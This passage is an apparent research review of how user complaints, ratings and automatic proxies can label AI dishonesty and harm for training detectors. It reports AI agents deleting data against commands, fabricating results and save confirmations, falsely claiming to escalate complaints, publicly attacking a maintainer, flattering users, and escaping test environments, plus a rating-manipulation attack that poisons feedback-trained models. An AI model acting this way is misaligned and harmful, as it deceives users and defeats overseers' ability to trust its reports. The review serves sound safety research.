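| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or somewhat doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behavior that is limited in scope | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a skeptical expert | 29 |
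| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behavior | 0 |

The prompt tells the model to choose the lower of two possible scores, to assume a "mundane error" when in doubt, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript. It also heavily penalizes complaints about refusals, political bias and behavior that the user provoked. This should remove most of the honest refusals that cause serious problems in the running example.

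One case accounted for 112 of the 895 credible posts. An alignment director at Meta had described how her agent deleted her emails while ignoring her commands to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building personal AI agents. Counting each post as an independent accusation would have given this case an eighth of the total weight. The researchers therefore used software to merge posts with similar wording, as well as posts that linked the same product to the same kind of action within 60 days. They then inspected every group of three or more posts with Claude's help.

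They did not always merge posts about the same incident. They counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, although by their own description two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same erased codebase, and one is a round-up of several cases.

### Testing the scorer on 52 posts

To choose the scoring model, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts apply the rubric to 52 posts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. The two experts' agreement was 0.70. The researchers then ran nine language models three times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, with an average of 0.77.

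This doesn't mean that the model judges posts better than a person. The consensus was usually the mean of the experts' two scores, which is steadier than either score alone and so easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the winning model using the same 52 posts, which favors a model that happened to fit those posts. The experts saw only the post, so agreeing with them doesn't establish that the AI system did what the user claimed.

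A test of 52 posts is also too small to measure false alarms on the full collection. The model passed only 895 of 183,420 posts. If it wrongly passed one post in 400, about 460 of those 895 would be mistakes, but the test would probably not include any such mistake.

### Why so few accusations survive

Only 0.5% of the screened posts counted as credible. The posts can't show how often AI systems scheme, because nobody knows how many conversations with AI took place without anyone posting about them. The columnist Bordoloi divides the 698 incidents by about 180,000 posts, gets 0.39%, and infers that AI systems do not scheme 99.61% of the time, but this is a rate per post, not per conversation.

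The share of posts that pass the filter does not measure how often users are right. Many of the screened posts contain no accusation, and the filter rejects many correct ones. Suppose 100 people truthfully complain that an assistant invented a source, and 60 of them attach no transcript. Those 60 complaints score 0. The other 40 score 1, because the rubric treats an invented source as an ordinary error unless something suggests the assistant was acting strategically. The filter therefore rejects all 100 complaints, even though they are all correct.

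Conversely, some surviving accusations may be wrong. A screenshot can be fake or can leave out the instruction that caused the behavior. Links to shared chats are harder to fake, but the user may still have steered the conversation. Several of the published examples include a confession from the AI. In one, a coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed, then said it had done so "so you'd stop being angry". The invented results are good evidence of a false report, but the confession is weak evidence of motive, since a system that tends to agree with users may also agree with an accusation.

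The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Bordoloi objects that the agent's owner may have ordered the attack. The owner later published the agent's instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in them designed to cause this behavior. The instructions are better evidence than a screenshot, though their value depends on the owner's honesty. The strongest case in the collection mainly involves manipulation rather than concealment, since the agent attacked Shambaugh in public.

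The most damaging cases may not involve deception. For example, the coding agent Claude Code deleted a service's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain such cases, and they call the line between incompetence and different goals "inherently blurred".

Earlier critics raised the same problem about laboratory research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that methods for studying AI scheming were not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. It compares them to attempts to teach apes language, which failed partly because researchers never settled what would count as evidence. Publishing a rubric partly addresses this, because readers can see the standard and dispute it. The Internet Governance Project (2026) complains that people with a stake in AI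 autonomy design experiments to find it. Posts about ordinary use don't come from staged experiments, but researchers who search them only for misbehavior still can't learn how often agents behave well.

### Did misbehavior rise fivefold?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their data as in the first. They compared this increase with two measures of how much people were posting.

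| | Oct 12 – Nov 12 | Feb 9 – Mar 12 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

Incidents increased because the number of screened posts grew 1.7-fold and the share of those posts that became incidents grew 2.9-fold, from 0.21% to 0.61%. The rise in that share is far too large to be due to chance.

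However, neither comparison measures how much people use AI agents. If users gave agents three times as many tasks and the agents misbehaved at the same rate, well-documented incidents would triple even if general complaints stayed flat. Several more capable coding models also came out during these five months. According to the paper, the cause could be wider use, more capable models, a greater tendency to misbehave, or a change in what people report.

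The computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the rise mainly to OpenClaw, according to Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?*, a summary of one of his videos. He argues that OpenClaw's public launch in January 2026 let ordinary users build agents with few safeguards, and that these users then posted about the results. His explanation is a good reason not to infer that any given model became more deceptive, but it doesn't cast doubt on the incidents themselves, since more agents with access to people's files would cause more real accidents.

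Newport also points to a spike in late February, when the story of the deleted emails went viral. The 112 posts about that story count as one incident, so they can't explain the spike directly. But a viral story may encourage other people to post accusations they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Later counts don't show steady growth. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the three researchers work, now runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. June's count must therefore have been a little over 150, about half the 319 incidents of the February–March period. If the method stayed the same, July's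 increase returned the count to roughly its February–March level.

Public attention may also have contributed to the July increase. By early September, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), people had been talking about "rogue" agents for months, and agents had escaped their test environments in three major incidents. This attention could lead users to notice more misbehavior and to describe ordinary failures in more sinister terms. For training a detector, however, whether each accusation is correct matters more than the dispute over growth.

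### Half a million complaints on Reddit

For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They used a language model to select about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or serious distress about such a harm. The entire analysis, including later sorting into categories, cost about $3,500 in computing.

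To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. The reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97 correspond to 35 relevant posts among those kept and one among those rejected.

That recall figure is too high for the full collection, because the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 102,000 posts and correctly kept about 402,000, which gives a recall of 80%. This estimate depends on a single relevant post among the 50 rejected posts sampled, and with two it would drop to 66%.

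Precision here measures only whether a post describes an AI harm. Nobody checked whether the descriptions were true, and Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as noisy traces of people's experience.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing, so problems that nobody experiences individually, such as the concentration of power, rarely appear. Software developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases in the Observatory's sample. These collections are therefore much more likely to include an agent that lies about a test result than one that misleads a pensioner about a benefit claim.

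### Which faults users notice and what they call them

The Reddit posts fall into twelve main categories, and one post can belong to several. Some of the categories are:

| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration and dissatisfaction | 259,820 | 45% |
| Invented facts and other errors | 94,005 | 16% |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% |
| Technical failures | 80,345 | 14% |
| Autonomous agents and tool use | 50,670 | 9% |
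| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% |

Nearly 100,000 posts concern minor annoyances, such as wordy answers. There is no category for an AI system that deliberately lies to its user. "Misleading content" covers deepfakes, propaganda, exaggerated marketing and low-quality AI content, and the category for invented facts explicitly concerns unreliability, not malice.

The same behavior can therefore get different labels in the two collections. One Reddit user said an agent had repeatedly described a system as "fully set up" when its backend did not exist. Rowe and colleagues discuss this under tool-calling errors. In a similar case on X, Claude Opus 4.6 twice said it had saved files when it had not, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues list it as strategic deception. A detector trained on both collections would receive contradictory labels unless the developer first decided whether a false report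 of success counts as dishonesty when the motive is unclear.

Users also disagree about what counts as a fault. Some posts complain about "sycophancy and excessive agreement", a recurring concern extracted by the language model. About 8,500 others express grief over a companion or model that changed or disappeared. These posts spiked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. One user missed the old model's tone and called it a "safe space". A developer who measured harm by the number of complaints could end up training a detector to penalize a less flattering model.

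Complaints can reveal new problems quickly. Reddit posts about agents taking actions users had not approved rose steeply in early 2026, around the same time as posts on X. The increase was therefore probably not specific to one platform, although publicity about OpenClaw could have affected both.

### Incident databases

Incident databases, by contrast, rely heavily on journalists to decide what is worth recording. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this favors novel or emotional stories and measurable harm over technical cases. They found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they identified. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, about half as many as the Observatory recorded in July alone. The two counts are not directly comparable,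 since the database also covers harms that people cause with AI.

The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers the entire study of nearly 700 cases on X. Another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers all of July's 300-plus reports. The monitor therefore counts news events, so a developer who used its entries as labels would give hundreds of accusations the same weight as one widely reported scam.

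Companies' own disclosures have another bias. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much worse incidents. Ranking developers by this list would penalize the company that disclosed the most.

### Official routes, and an imaginary one

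Some governments are creating official channels for complaints. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Deception qualifies only if a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Falsely telling a user that their files were saved would not qualify. The channel may collect a few important cases, but it will not supply thousands of labels for everyday dishonesty.

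Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators can't confirm every report, but a cluster of similar ones can justify an investigation. Public accusations against AI may be most useful in the same way.

Users also complain to the AI system itself, which may falsely claim to have passed the complaint on. In 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian user it had drawn into a long delusion about a mathematical discovery, that it had escalated their conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the transcript and found that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a similar case in which Grok, the chatbot built into X, spent months inventing ticket numbers, review queues and waiting times for a user who had submitted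 edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia.

If an AI system falsely tells a user that it has reported their complaint to the developer, a user who believes it has no reason to complain again, so the complaint never reaches the developer. But the developer knows whether its system can file reports. If it can't, every claim to have filed one is false, and a simple labeling rule could find these claims without user flags.

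### What these collections can train

The Reddit dataset could train a program to sort complaints by topic, so that reviewers see accusations of dishonesty before complaints about price. It can't train a detector that reads AI outputs, because the public version contains only summaries of what users wrote, not the conversations they were complaining about.

The 698 incidents from X are closer to the data needed to train a detector, since nearly all of them include some of the system's own words. At 14 minutes each, experts could review them all in about 163 hours, though they would be uncertain about many of the screenshots. They would also have to separate lies from accidents, because an agent that openly deletes the wrong files is not being dishonest.

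Neither collection provides reliable examples of good behavior, because posts that scored below 5 may include correct accusations. Ordinary conversations from the developer's records could serve as unlabeled data, but whether users post about a lie depends on its content, as does whether they flag it.

Users tend to screenshot the moment when they confront the system and it apologizes, so a detector trained on these screenshots could learn to recognize the argument instead of the lie that caused it. A developer can reduce this problem by finding the original conversation in its records and removing everything from the first accusation onward.

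The developer can use a confirmed case to search for others. If an agent falsely reported saving one user's files, its logs may contain the same false report in thousands of conversations that nobody posted. Comparing each report with the record of what the agent did would correctly label both the lies and the honest reports, including lies that users never noticed.

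## Ratings and reactions collected inside AI products

Few users bother to post a screenshot, but rating an answer takes one tap, and the developer already stores every follow-up message. The developer also has the whole conversation, so nobody has to guess what a screenshot left out. However, ratings and follow-up messages measure whether the user was pleased, so they can miss misbehavior that users like.

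### Harmful conversations with above-average ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations with Anthropic's Claude might undermine people's judgment. They call an exchange disempowering if it moves a user toward false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Since it is rarely possible to tell a user's values from a transcript, they measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such an outcome. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

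| Form | Moderate | Severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

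A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form. In tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the Opus ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a mild case rated as moderate as agreement.

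The rates come from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. Sharma and colleagues also applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over the preceding year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, for all three forms and consistently across topics.

Ratings fell well below the baseline when the conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their own values by following the AI's advice or moral judgments. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted, then returned and wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave above-average ratings. Waiting for the consequences therefore improves the labels only if the user recognizes the mistake.

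These comparisons don't prove that users like being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. A conversation with the potential for harm also may not have caused any, and someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good draft has good reason to be pleased. The case for treating a positive rating as a labeling error is strongest where the AI confirmed a delusion.

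In those cases, the ratings wrongly favor the harmful conversations. Most errors in the running example were missing flags, which make a lie look like any other conversation, whereas a thumbs-up makes it look better than the others. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 30% of ordinary conversations and 20% of those that feed a false belief. A detector that learned these rates perfectly would rank every harmful conversation below every ordinary one, for an AUC of 0, and more ratings would only reinforce the wrong order. Reversing all the scores isn't a solution either, because a thumbs-down on an invented quotation correctly signals misbehavior.

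Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. The model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. Unlike the users, who appeared to prefer such answers, the model did not favor them, but it would be little use for detecting them.

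### Why agreement earns good ratings

Experiments can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who rates it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had blamed the person asking for advice, then read an AI answer that either supported that person or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

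Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

A 9% difference is of little use for predicting any single rating, but training averages over many ratings, so even a small, consistent preference can shape what a model learns.

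In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and that this can damage relationships. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its answers, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who added such a warning might see sycophantic answers lose some of their advantage in the ratings while still influencing users as much as before.

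### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described what can happen when models are trained on ratings like these. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

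OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

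User approval misled OpenAI again in a small trial before the release, when users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to check their concern, and it released the model because of the users' reactions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

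OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests that, when training a detector, a thumbs-down can count as a weak vote for "bad", but a thumbs-up should count as an abstention, at least in conversations about personal matters.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave that reaction as they end a conversation. The model had learned when people react as well as what they like, and a detector trained on reactions could do the same.

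### What users say next

Even users who never press a rating button often comment on an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such comments in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. The researchers sorted each user message after the first into one of six classes, which were praise, no feedback, and four kinds of negative feedback. The negative kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

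Extracting this feedback automatically introduces errors. Liu and colleagues labeled 109 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to label every message. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of the actual feedback. A newer model would probably do better. Even perfect extraction would only show that a user wanted something different.

Negative feedback often has nothing to do with misbehavior. In this scheme, even a request to label the y-axis of a plot counts as negative feedback. In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of all user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to separate general criticism from personal preference, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan after asking for one. The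 model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback as criticism that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before negative feedback as before praise or in a random sample. This is more encouraging than the running example, in which users often flag honest refusals. Unwelcome refusals may therefore contaminate follow-up messages less than they contaminate flags. However, the logs are mostly from 2023 and early 2024, and people may use a report button differently from a reply.

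Praise was the more troubling signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and praised it to encourage more harmful answers. A developer who labeled praised answers "good" would train a detector to classify successful jailbreaks as good.

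Liu and colleagues then tested whether negative feedback could improve a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to old requests, either from scratch or after seeing the user's complaint, and the researchers trained two small models on those answers. The table shows their scores with the WildChat data. MT-Bench has short test questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

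| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the hard ones. With LMSYS data, it also hurt both on WildBench. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid follows them less closely. A simpler method, which rewards praised answers and discourages criticized ones, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score and raised Mistral's.

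Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback contains more information than such tests show. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only inactive ones. A small model repaired 43% of the answers on its own and 78% with simulated user feedback. A larger model repaired 86% on its own and 96% with feedback. But when another model compared the larger model's two repairs, it more often chose the one made without feedback.

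Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train models on them, so the reply doesn't overturn the training results. They repeated the test on real conversations, and feedback helped there too, but their automatic check of whether a repair worked agreed poorly with human judgments on those conversations. The test with planted errors does show that a user's correction can expose a fault that a model would miss if it read only the answer.

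### Mood selects, a judge diagnoses

OpenAI has used reactions without relying on users to be right. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a two-stage search of ChatGPT conversations. A reasoning model first looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity. Other steps group similar cases to help researchers see patterns.

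Conversations in which the mood soured were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan reports this ratio but not the two underlying rates. The ratio could also be too high, because a judge that has just read an angry message and has to look for its cause may find fault more readily.

Suppose the ratio is right, 1% of 100,000 conversations contain a violation, and the user's mood sours in 5% of them.

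| | Mood soured | Mood did not sour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |
| No violation | 4,905 | 94,095 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Mood is a nearly useless label here. If the developer marked every conversation where the user's mood soured as "bad", 98% of those labels would be wrong, and 905 violations would count as "good". Mood alone has an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the user flags in the running example. People get upset about their jobs, their relationships or a program that won't run, so a detector trained on these labels would mostly learn to recognize distress.

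Using the same signal to choose which conversations to review cuts the time a reviewer needs to find one violation from the earlier 23 hours to about 12. Adding a model judge as a second stage helps more. If the judge matched the earlier yes-or-no detector (80% of violations caught, 5% false alarms), 24% of its alarms on soured conversations would be correct, up from 14% on random ones. A reviewer checking those alarms would confirm about one violation an hour. This assumes the judge is equally accurate whatever the user's mood.

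Mood can also lead the search to a conversation for the wrong reason, and the second-stage judge can still find a problem there. One user asked ChatGPT to help make a girl cry and received increasingly harsh tactics. The search picked out the conversation because the user grew anxious about her reply, but the judge flagged it because ChatGPT had helped to hurt someone else. Another user asked for help with messages pleading for a gift card. The search wrongly classified the pleas as the user's own distress, and the judge identified a possible romance scam.

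Sheahan compared three judges on a test set with expert labels. GPT-5 detected misbehavior and rated its severity better than the older o3, which did better than o1. The improvement in detection came from finding more of the real problems. Giving a judge more time to reason helped less than using a more capable model. The test set contained a higher share of problems than ordinary traffic, so precision on ordinary conversations would be lower.

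A model acting as a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it examines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose between a corrected answer and one that still contained the planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it could fix without help, but 72% of the time on errors it needed feedback to fix. A judge should therefore see the user's objections, which may contain the only clue to the error, but the final detector should not see them if it has to work before the user reacts.

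A judge cannot find violations in conversations that the first stage leaves out. In the example, searching only conversations that soured misses more than 90% of violations. Sheahan uses mood only to choose conversations for inspection, not as a training target, which avoids rewarding a model for keeping users happy.

### A few determined raters

Users can also manipulate ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user could change how a feedback-trained model answers everyone, using only ordinary messages and ratings. A few hundred interactions were enough to make the model state invented facts, repeat fake financial news or write insecure code. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine testing might not reveal the damage.

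The experiments used small models, and in the main experiments the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples. One person's share of the ratings in a popular product would be far smaller. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a product's size would protect it less than it seems to. The attacks targeted chatbots, but a detector trained on the same ratings could probably also learn to accept a falsehood that someone had repeatedly approved. The troll filters described earlier would help only if their preliminary model could identify such approvals as wrong.

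### What users can and cannot see

Users often don't visibly react when an AI fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to search 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures of any kind, most of which were probably mistakes rather than misbehavior. Claude found failures in 63% of the conversations. Of these failed conversations, 79% contained no open sign from the user that anything was wrong, 12% had clearly visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

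The 79% is partly a result of how people used the service. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object in writing. Among longer conversations, the invisible share drops to 50%. The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain, because Potts and Sudhof measured how often two AI models agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with human experts. They repeated the analysis with answers from newer models and found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But that test used only single-message conversations with no real user to respond, so it is weak evidence of what users notice today.

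Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. Users complain most readily in this area, but Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in under 1% of software development conversations, compared with about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle.

The cases above suggest what to expect from different kinds of misbehavior:

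| What the AI does | What the user notices | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to work in the background and invents progress | Nothing arrives | Complaint, hours later |
| Writes code that deletes too much | The data are gone | Complaint |
| Denies an earthquake that the user felt | A conflict with experience | Correction |
| Invents a fact that the user can't easily check | Nothing | None, or thanks |
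| Confirms a false belief | Welcome support | Thumbs-up |
| Answers a harmful request | A useful answer | Praise |
| Helps the user hurt someone else | Perhaps nothing | None from the victim, who is not in the chat |

Detectors trained on reactions will therefore learn mostly from the first three rows, because users don't complain about lies they believe. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT falsely promised to work in the background, and the user found out because they waited for hours and received nothing. If ChatGPT had delivered a convincing but invented result, the user might have given it a thumbs-up.

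## Experiments: automatic proxies as labels for AI dishonesty and harm

Some labels don't depend on what users notice. A program can check whether the AI system refused a request, researchers can set up a situation in which they know the true answer, or another AI model can judge each conversation. These methods take little enough work that researchers can label every case. But each label measures something slightly different from harm or dishonesty, and a detector trained on it learns to predict that instead.

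### Refusal as a proxy for harm

AI systems refuse many harmful requests, so refused requests are an easy source of harmful examples. Latent Guard, a monitor that looks for harmful requests in a model's activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), uses them this way. Its basic training set for each model looks like this:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 0 |
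| Harmless requests | 0 | 100 |

A detector that predicts refusal fits these labels as well as one that recognizes harm. The original recipe also adds some harmful requests that the model answered. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rebuilt the monitor for 15 open models and found that adding these requests hardly helps, because the models answer almost none of the standard harmful requests. Refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of the 15 models.

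Latent Guard can read the activations at the end of the user's request or just before the reply begins. Mishra and colleagues tested what it detects at each position by comparing pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. They measured how closely a score follows each model's own behavior on these requests. The measure is 0 for a score that all models share, such as one that reflects only the request, and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Latent Guard got 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The same labels had produced a detector of harmful-sounding requests at the first position and largely a detector of refusal at the second.

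The difference doesn't show up in ordinary tests, since both readings had an AUC of at least 0.998 on requests like those in training. The researchers therefore used 2,248 requests reworded to look like the wrong class. The models refused 4.5% of the harmless ones. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

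| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier | 39.5% |

Much of the apparent lead of the best detector, the reading just before the reply, comes from a flaw in the comparison. A rule counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 audited replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in words not on the list, and the detector gets credit for catching many of these near-refusals. For example, when asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, one model replied that no credible evidence supports the claim, and the rule counted this as an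 answer.

A test with better labels supports this reading. A simple detector at the same position, trained on labels based on harm rather than behavior, caught 8 points more than the model's refusals did with 100 training examples per class, but 2.5 points fewer with 2,000. The harm labels had pulled it away from predicting refusal, which was the source of its advantage.

A detector trained to predict a model's refusals also learns the model's mistakes. One model refused to list synonyms for "happy" that a user could "murder" in an essay, and the detector flagged the request too. A more serious problem is that developers most need a detector when the model would fully comply with a harmful request, and this kind of detector is least useful in those cases.

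If a developer had labeled every response without a refusal phrase as helping with a harmful request, only about 10% of those labels would have been correct in the audited sample.

### False answers and deceptive answers

Telling a model to answer falsely and labeling everything it then writes as a lie can produce very inaccurate labels of deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) shows this by giving three open models the same questions under different instructions and having another model, GPT-5-Nano, flag deceptive responses. This monitor saw the question, the model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. It needed evidence of an attempt to mislead someone before flagging a response. A wrong answer was not enough, and neither was obeying an instruction to give one. The monitor's flags agreed well with human annotators' (an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive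 responses).

The table shows the share of responses it flagged on two sets of questions that put models under pressure to deceive.

| Model | DeceptionBench, neutral instruction | DeceptionBench, told to answer falsely | MASK, neutral instruction | MASK, told to answer falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 98% | 27% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 68% | 8% | 73% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 57% | 90% | 22% | 82% |

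If a developer labeled GLM's answers on DeceptionBench by the instruction alone, 57% of the "honest" labels and 10% of the "deceptive" ones would differ from the monitor's. For Qwen on MASK, a third of the "deceptive" labels would differ. The instruction is a much better proxy on another set of questions without such pressure, where the monitor flagged at most 1% of responses to the neutral instruction.

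It is easier to check whether an answer is false than whether it is deceptive, but the two are different. Asad and colleagues also asked the models to rate how likely their own answers were to be correct. Low ratings identified deceptive responses with an AUC of up to 0.99 when the model was instructed to answer falsely and up to 0.89 when it was not. They then tested models that other researchers had trained to give false answers to certain yes-or-no questions, and used factual correctness as the label instead of the monitor's flag. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be correct, and the signal became weaker.

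It is unclear whether such an answer is a lie or an error the model learned in training. A factual check labels both "false", so a developer who wants to detect lies needs evidence about what the model believed. The distinction may not matter to a developer who wants to protect users from misinformation.

### Correct labels from the wrong setting

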